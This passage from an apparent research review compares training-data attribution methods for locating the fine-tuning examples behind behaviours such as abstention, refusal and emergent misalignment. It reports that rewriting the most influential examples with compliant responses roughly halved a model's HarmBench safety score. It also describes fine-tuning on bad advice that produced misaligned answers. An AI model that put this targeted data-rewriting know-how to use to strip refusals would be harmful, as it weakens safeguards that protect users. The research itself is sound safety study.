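Filtering clearly affected most of the grammar but had little effect on the facts, even though it removed the sentences most likely to state them, so many of the correct answers must have had other support. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities. These sentences might have helped cause the correct answers, but the researchers did not test this by removing them separately. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ran that kind of test for grammar and found that sentences without a grammatical pattern can still support it.

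Sindlinger and colleagues scored every token in a sentence and ranked the data both with and without subtracting the influence on an incorrect sentence. The two rankings were fairly similar for quantifiers, question word order and facts. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", only the ranking with the subtraction found the removed data, which retraining had confirmed as a source.

BM25 found the removed data for reflexive pronouns every time without using a model's gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed for each amount of data, so some queries may have changed from right to wrong by chance.

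### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) examines why removing influential fine-tuning examples often has no more effect than removing random ones. The researchers studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 examples by influence on abstention and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses.

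The target function covered every token of 300 short abstention sentences, such as "I cannot determine which jersey design is the most iconic." It averaged the log-probabilities within each sentence and then across sentences. The outcome was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the retrained model abstained, as scored by a judge model.

Deletion and extra weight had unstable effects on the four models tested, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and did not reliably beat the same changes to random examples. Deleting more or fewer examples did not produce a consistent trend. Replacing the responses with abstentions had a much clearer effect:

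| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most positive influence, rewritten | Most negative influence, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | **49.0%** |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | **63.2%** |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | **62.8%** | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | **63.3%** |

The pattern was similar for refusals of harmful requests. OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.841 on HarmBench when its training data was unchanged. It scored 0.825 after the researchers deleted the examples that should have supported refusal most, and 0.806 after they deleted random examples. Replacing the responses in the same influential examples with compliant ones lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

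On OLMo2-1B, the researchers also selected examples by gradient size, training loss and several other measures. Selecting by influence produced the largest lasting effects, so gradient size does not explain its advantage.

However, rewriting tests something different from deletion. It shows that these instructions are useful for teaching abstention, perhaps because many of them already concern unanswerable questions, but it does not show that the original responses caused the model to abstain. The paper also makes this distinction.

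Dilution by surrounding text probably does not explain why deletion failed, because the scored responses contain little except the abstention. But another language model wrote those responses, so a training example could make their particular sentences more likely without making the model abstain more often in its own words. Similarly, a document can raise the probability of one refusal phrase more than another.

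### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

Two months earlier, researchers had met the same problem with a wider range of behaviours. They took OLMo 3 7B before its instruction fine-tuning and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. The behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible, fine-tuned again, and had a judge model score the new model's answers to 100 questions. Removing these examples was generally no more effective than removing random ones, with refusal the main exception.

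The researchers ranked the data in four ways. One was EK-FAC influence on a set of queries for each behaviour, though the description does not specify which response tokens were scored. The other three used a classifier trained on the model's activations, the change in activations during fine-tuning, and a language model's rating of each training example. These three do not score output tokens, so a poor token mask cannot explain why they failed too.

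To test the methods on a behaviour with a known cause, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data lowered the rate to 13.9% when the half was chosen at random, 12.2% when it was chosen using EK-FAC, and zero when it was chosen using the language model's ratings. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even though a known set of examples caused the misalignment, so its failure on the broader behaviours is only weak evidence that no such set caused them. The failure of the language model's ratings is stronger evidence, because removing data with them eliminated the misalignment in this test.

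The researchers also trained models on only the coding examples or only the reasoning examples. Many of the broad behaviours still appeared, but refusal was again an exception. Adding examples with high refusal scores to the coding data restored it.

### Bad advice with unequal effects

Filtering worked better in a narrower setting. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then collected ten responses to each of 44 unrelated questions and had a judge model score how well each response fitted human values.

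They scored every token of each response, but weighted the responses by their grades. Apart from details of scaling, the target function is

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(a_{qi} - \bar{a}_q\bigr)\log p_\theta(y_{qi} \mid x_q)$$

Here $a_{qi}$ is the grade of response $i$ to question $q$, and $\bar{a}_q$ is the average grade for that question. The weights for each question add up to zero, so a training example that makes all ten responses more likely by the same amount has no influence on $f$. An example that favours the badly graded responses lowers $f$. The weighting removes some of what the responses have in common without requiring a hand-written alternative.

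For each filtered dataset, Paulo and colleagues retrained the model with 12 combinations of initial parameters and data order. The table gives approximate rates of misaligned answers after they removed 20% of the examples. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
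| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

A five-point change would be hard to detect in a single run. With 440 answers and a rate near 45%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.4 points. With 12 runs, it falls to about 0.7 points if the answers are independent.

Rankings by training loss or by length predicted little. The study did not test ranking by gradient size alone. Its gradient-similarity ranking worked almost as well as EK-FAC, and gradient size cannot explain that success because the ranking used cosines, which ignore size. The study used the same questions for ranking and evaluation, but rankings based on half of them gave similar results.

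The ranking was informative throughout its range. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on each tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential. Some of the difference may reflect how well the models learned the task. Training on only the least influential 20% also reduced bad answers to career questions from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

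These results show that a whole-response score can identify real causes when grades determine the weights. The researchers did not test a narrower mask, which might have worked better or worse.

### Wrong data or no small set of causes

If removing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour no more than removing random ones, the mask may have led the attribution to rank the wrong examples highest, or the behaviour may not depend on any small set of examples.

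There is evidence for both explanations. A method that fails under one score may succeed under another. On FTRACE-TREX, for example, TRAK found far more consequential examples once the ranking used log-odds. That change applied to the score on the training tokens, but a poor choice of output tokens could hide a set of responsible training examples in the same way.

For most of the broad behaviours in the OLMo experiment, the second explanation seems more likely. Rankings without a token mask also failed, and narrow slices of the data were enough to produce many of the behaviours. The model may already have been capable of them. Before any instruction fine-tuning, it often continued the beginning of an assistant's answer in the expected way, so fine-tuning on almost any conversations might be enough to bring the behaviours out. In this check, the exceptions were refusal and telling users that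 their feelings are valid, which fine-tuning did seem to teach. Filtering reduced only refusal, so the attribution could still have failed to find the data that taught the model to validate feelings.

Removing training examples that cause a behaviour can have little effect if the remaining examples teach the same behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset. Removing the most influential 20% therefore leaves more than enough examples to produce the misalignment, so the small effect of removal understates how much misalignment the removed examples can produce.

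To separate these possibilities, the analyst could divide the training data by source, such as coding, mathematics and conversation, and train a model on each slice for the same number of steps. This shows which sources can produce the behaviour without using any attribution method. If some slices do not produce it, the analyst can add the top examples under each mask to one of those slices and train again. Unlike removal, this test works even when the full dataset contains many substitutes. The controls would be random examples and examples with large gradients.

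| Slices that produce the behaviour | Result of adding top examples to another slice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | Not applicable | No small set is necessary |
| Some | Only one mask's examples produce it | The other mask named the wrong data |
| Some | Both masks' examples produce it, but removing either set from the full data has little effect | Many examples can substitute for one another |
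| Some | Neither mask's examples produce it, but a large random sample from the productive slices does | Both masks missed the causes, or the attribution method is too inaccurate |

The first row needs a further check because every slice might contain a few examples of the behaviour. Bold text, for instance, can appear in answers about code and in ordinary conversation. When the OLMo researchers removed the bold formatting from training examples, the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. An informal replication suggested that removing it from other parts of the data does have an effect, so the explanation for the behaviour remains uncertain.

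Planting a behaviour could help to separate the two possibilities left by the last row. The analyst would add a few hundred examples that teach a new behaviour, similar in length and position to the original, such as a distinctive way of declining a request, and rank the data again under both masks. If the method doesn't rank the planted examples highly under either mask, the method is probably at fault. If it does under one, the method can work with that mask, and the original failure is more likely due to something particular to the original behaviour or its data.

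No published study appears to have retrained models on data selected under different token masks for the same responses, apart from a small test of five-token and ten-token windows by He and colleagues.
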